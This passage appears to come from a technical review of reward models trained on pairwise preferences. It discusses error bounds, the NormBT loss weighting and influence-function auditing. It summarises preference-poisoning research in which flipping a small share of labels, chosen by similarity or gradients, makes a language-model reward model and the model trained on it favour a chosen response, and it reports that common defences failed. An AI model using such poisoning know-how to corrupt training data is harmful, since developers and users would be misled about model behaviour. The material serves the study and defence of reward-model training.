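Ignoring logarithmic factors and the network's depth, the bound on the average error shrinks as n^(−q/(q+d)), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the dimension of the embedding. The value of q is larger when the reward is smoother or near-certain outcomes are rarer. If q = 4 and d = 10, halving this factor takes about 11 times as many comparisons. If d = 4,096, it takes 2^1025 times as many. The theorem justifies the method in principle, but the rate is too slow to be useful for an embedding of realistic size unless the reward is extraordinarily smooth.

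Reward gaps also converge across a large part of the embedding space, although the bound is looser for pairs with a nearly certain outcome. The theorem bounds the average error over pairs like those in the data, so it doesn't guarantee accurate rewards in regions the comparisons miss. It also assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't cover deliberately flipped labels.

### Larger updates for more distant pairs

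How much a comparison changes a neural reward model depends partly on how far apart the network places the two responses. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the gradient for the last layer has length

(1 − p)|z|,

where p is the model's probability for the recorded result. The first factor is the prediction error and the second is the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, they derive an upper bound proportional to the same product, assuming that similar representations have similar gradients.

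Their measurements agree with this. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew with distance. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Many of these pairs compare a correct solution to one with a single decisive mistake, so the model gets a weak signal from pairs in which a small difference matters most.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's distance. They tested it with two base models and two training sets of 80,000 comparisons. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

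| Base model and training data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

(The paper prints 75.24% for the second standard average, but the four category scores average 74.70%.)

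Most of the gain is in reasoning, as expected from the argument. The other categories changed less, and with Llama and the Skywork data, chat accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.8%. Removing the running average lowered the first model's overall score to 67.8%, well below its score with the standard loss, because the scale of the representations drifts during training.

According to the linear theory, the extra weight on distant pairs may not be a bias. If a linear model with fixed features is correct, longer difference vectors carry more information, and maximum likelihood already weights them efficiently. NormBT's advantage must therefore come from outside that case, such as from learned features, incomplete training or a reward that the features can't represent.

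NormBT would also change which flips are dangerous. In the earlier salt example, tasters compared soups one gram apart 100 times and soups five grams apart four times. The table shows the effect of applying NormBT's weights to that linear model, based on a short derivation that isn't in the paper.

| | Standard loss | NormBT weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in a one-gram gap from flipping a one-gram comparison | 0.020 | 0.033 |
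| Shift in a one-gram gap from flipping a five-gram comparison | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| Variance of a one-gram gap | 0.020 | 0.029 |

NormBT's weights remove the most dangerous target but make ordinary flips more effective. They also make near-identical pairs more dangerous. In the earlier example with 100 ordinary and 100 near-identical pairs, flipping one near-identical comparison moves the fitted weight by 0.036 instead of 0.004. Xie and colleagues tested accuracy but not resistance to attack.

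### Flipped labels in trained reward models

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the main early experiments on whether similarity identifies the most damaging labels. The attacker flips labels to make a reward model rank one target option above others (promotion) or below them (demotion). The experiments use hard targets, promoting the option with the lowest reward and demoting the one with the highest.

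They compared two ways of selecting labels. Distance-based selection picks comparisons with options similar to the target. Gradient-based selection uses the curvature of the training loss to estimate how labels affect the target's reward, much as the influence formula does.

| Setting | Better selection method | Best promotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of language-model responses | Only distance-based tested | Nearly 100% success with 0.3% of labels flipped |
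| Simulated robots (MuJoCo) | Gradient-based, with little difference at 1% to 5% | About 90% in one environment and just over 50% in two, with 10% |
| Atari games | Little difference for promotion, distance-based for demotion | Nearly 50% with 5% |
| Product recommendations, neural network | Distance-based, by a wide margin | 100% with 5% |
| Product recommendations, linear model | Gradient-based, slightly | 100% with 10% |

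The most alarming result is from the safety setting, where 0.3% is about 90 labels in a dataset of 30,000. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, as the reward model. They attribute the vulnerability to the dataset, which repeats the same prompts and responses across many comparisons, so a target often has many close copies. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost, and ran the others five times each.

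The poisoned rewards also affected language models trained on them. The language model originally gave a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. After training, it gave that response 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped.

The success of distance-based selection is compatible with the earlier finding that similarity is a poor guide to influence, because the two involve different measures. The earlier finding concerned the angle between two difference vectors, while Wu and colleagues measured the distance between single options. Their method resembles flipping an item's own losses in a comparison graph. In the voltage picture, those comparisons are also the most influential when every pair is compared equally often.

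The recommendation results fit the theory in another way. Curvature-based selection did slightly better on the linear model, where the influence formula works best, and much worse on the neural network. But the gradient-based methods were at a disadvantage on high-dimensional data. The most effective version first compressed the inputs to 20 dimensions and used a substitute network, so the experiment doesn't show that exact influence would also have done worse than distance-based selection.

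The linear model needed twice as many flips as the neural network for complete success, although their test accuracies were similar (91.5% and 92.3%). The neural network fitted all its training labels, while the linear model fitted 92.3% of them. A model that can fit individual labels without changing its rewards elsewhere may be easier to change near one target, but Wu and colleagues didn't isolate this cause.

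Test accuracy barely changed in most of the attacks, so it was a poor warning sign. Wu and colleagues tried three defences in the safety setting: removing statistical outliers, removing the comparisons with the highest loss, and training with randomised labels. None had a significant effect. Label randomisation worked better on recommendations. With 10% of labels flipped, it reduced the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and of demotion attacks to about 40%.

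The loss-based filter's failure is consistent with the earlier example, where two flips made a 2–2 record look unanimous. In the safety setting, flipping many comparisons of near-copies could have the same effect.

Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the labeling over many annotators and collecting several labels per comparison. Their safety data came from a larger dataset of about 330,000 question–answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of that larger dataset.

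### Do influence estimates predict the effect of retraining?

In a later experiment by Min and colleagues, influence did better than distance, although the task was to find false labels rather than choose which ones to flip. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in one dataset to favour longer responses and 4.17% in another to favour flattery. They then estimated each label's influence on the loss for a small validation set of trustworthy comparisons.

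The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than an untouched one. It was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for detectors based on distance or the model's uncertainty. The validation set has to suit the problem. When it came from a different dataset, the AUC for length fell to 0.62.

The method also found errors in the original data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. Reversing the most suspicious labels and retraining improved accuracy on the validation comparisons. This is evidence that the estimates predict the direction of change, but the researchers had used the same comparisons to select the labels.

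These results are weaker evidence for the H⁻¹ in the influence formula. To save computation, Min and colleagues replace H⁻¹ with

(1/λ) × the average of (I − vvᵀ/(λ + |v|²)),

where v is the gradient of one comparison's loss. The eigenvalues of the part subtracted from I add up to less than 1, so the formula can reduce fewer than ten directions by 10% or more. True curvature can differ greatly across thousands of directions. This short derivation suggests that in most directions the method behaves almost like plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't compare their estimates with exact influence at this scale.

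*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) used a closer approximation to H⁻¹ on a smaller reward model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, with about 8,500 comparisons of summaries. Removing the 10% of comparisons that looked most harmful and retraining raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 test comparisons, that gain is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

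Removing helpful comparisons gave a clearer result. After the researchers removed the 30% that gradient similarity rated most helpful, the retrained model did no better than guessing. When they used influence estimates to choose the 30%, accuracy fell only to about 56%. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, therefore worked better for finding helpful comparisons, although influence estimates seemed better for finding harmful ones.

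Neither result fairly tests the exact formula. The summaries were short, and the reward model never saw the posts they summarised. Training took only about 200 updates, so the gradient may have been far from zero at the end.

Both studies measure whether changing a selected group of labels improves accuracy. They don't report whether the predicted change in a particular reward gap matches the change after retraining, which an auditor of that gap needs to know. For neural networks in general, researchers often test such predictions on random subsets of the training data. As *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes, they retrain several times on each subset, average the results to reduce random variation, and check whether the predicted effects rank the subsets correctly.

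Predictions for single examples are harder to check. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment that removed one example at a time from the training data of a small network and retrained it. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero at first, because random starting points and data order affected the outputs far more than the missing example did. Averaging over a very large number of runs revealed the effect. For a large reward model, that many runs could require far too much compute. If two clean runs differ by 0.1 in a reward gap, one pair of runs can't confirm a prediction that a single flip moves the gap by 0.004.
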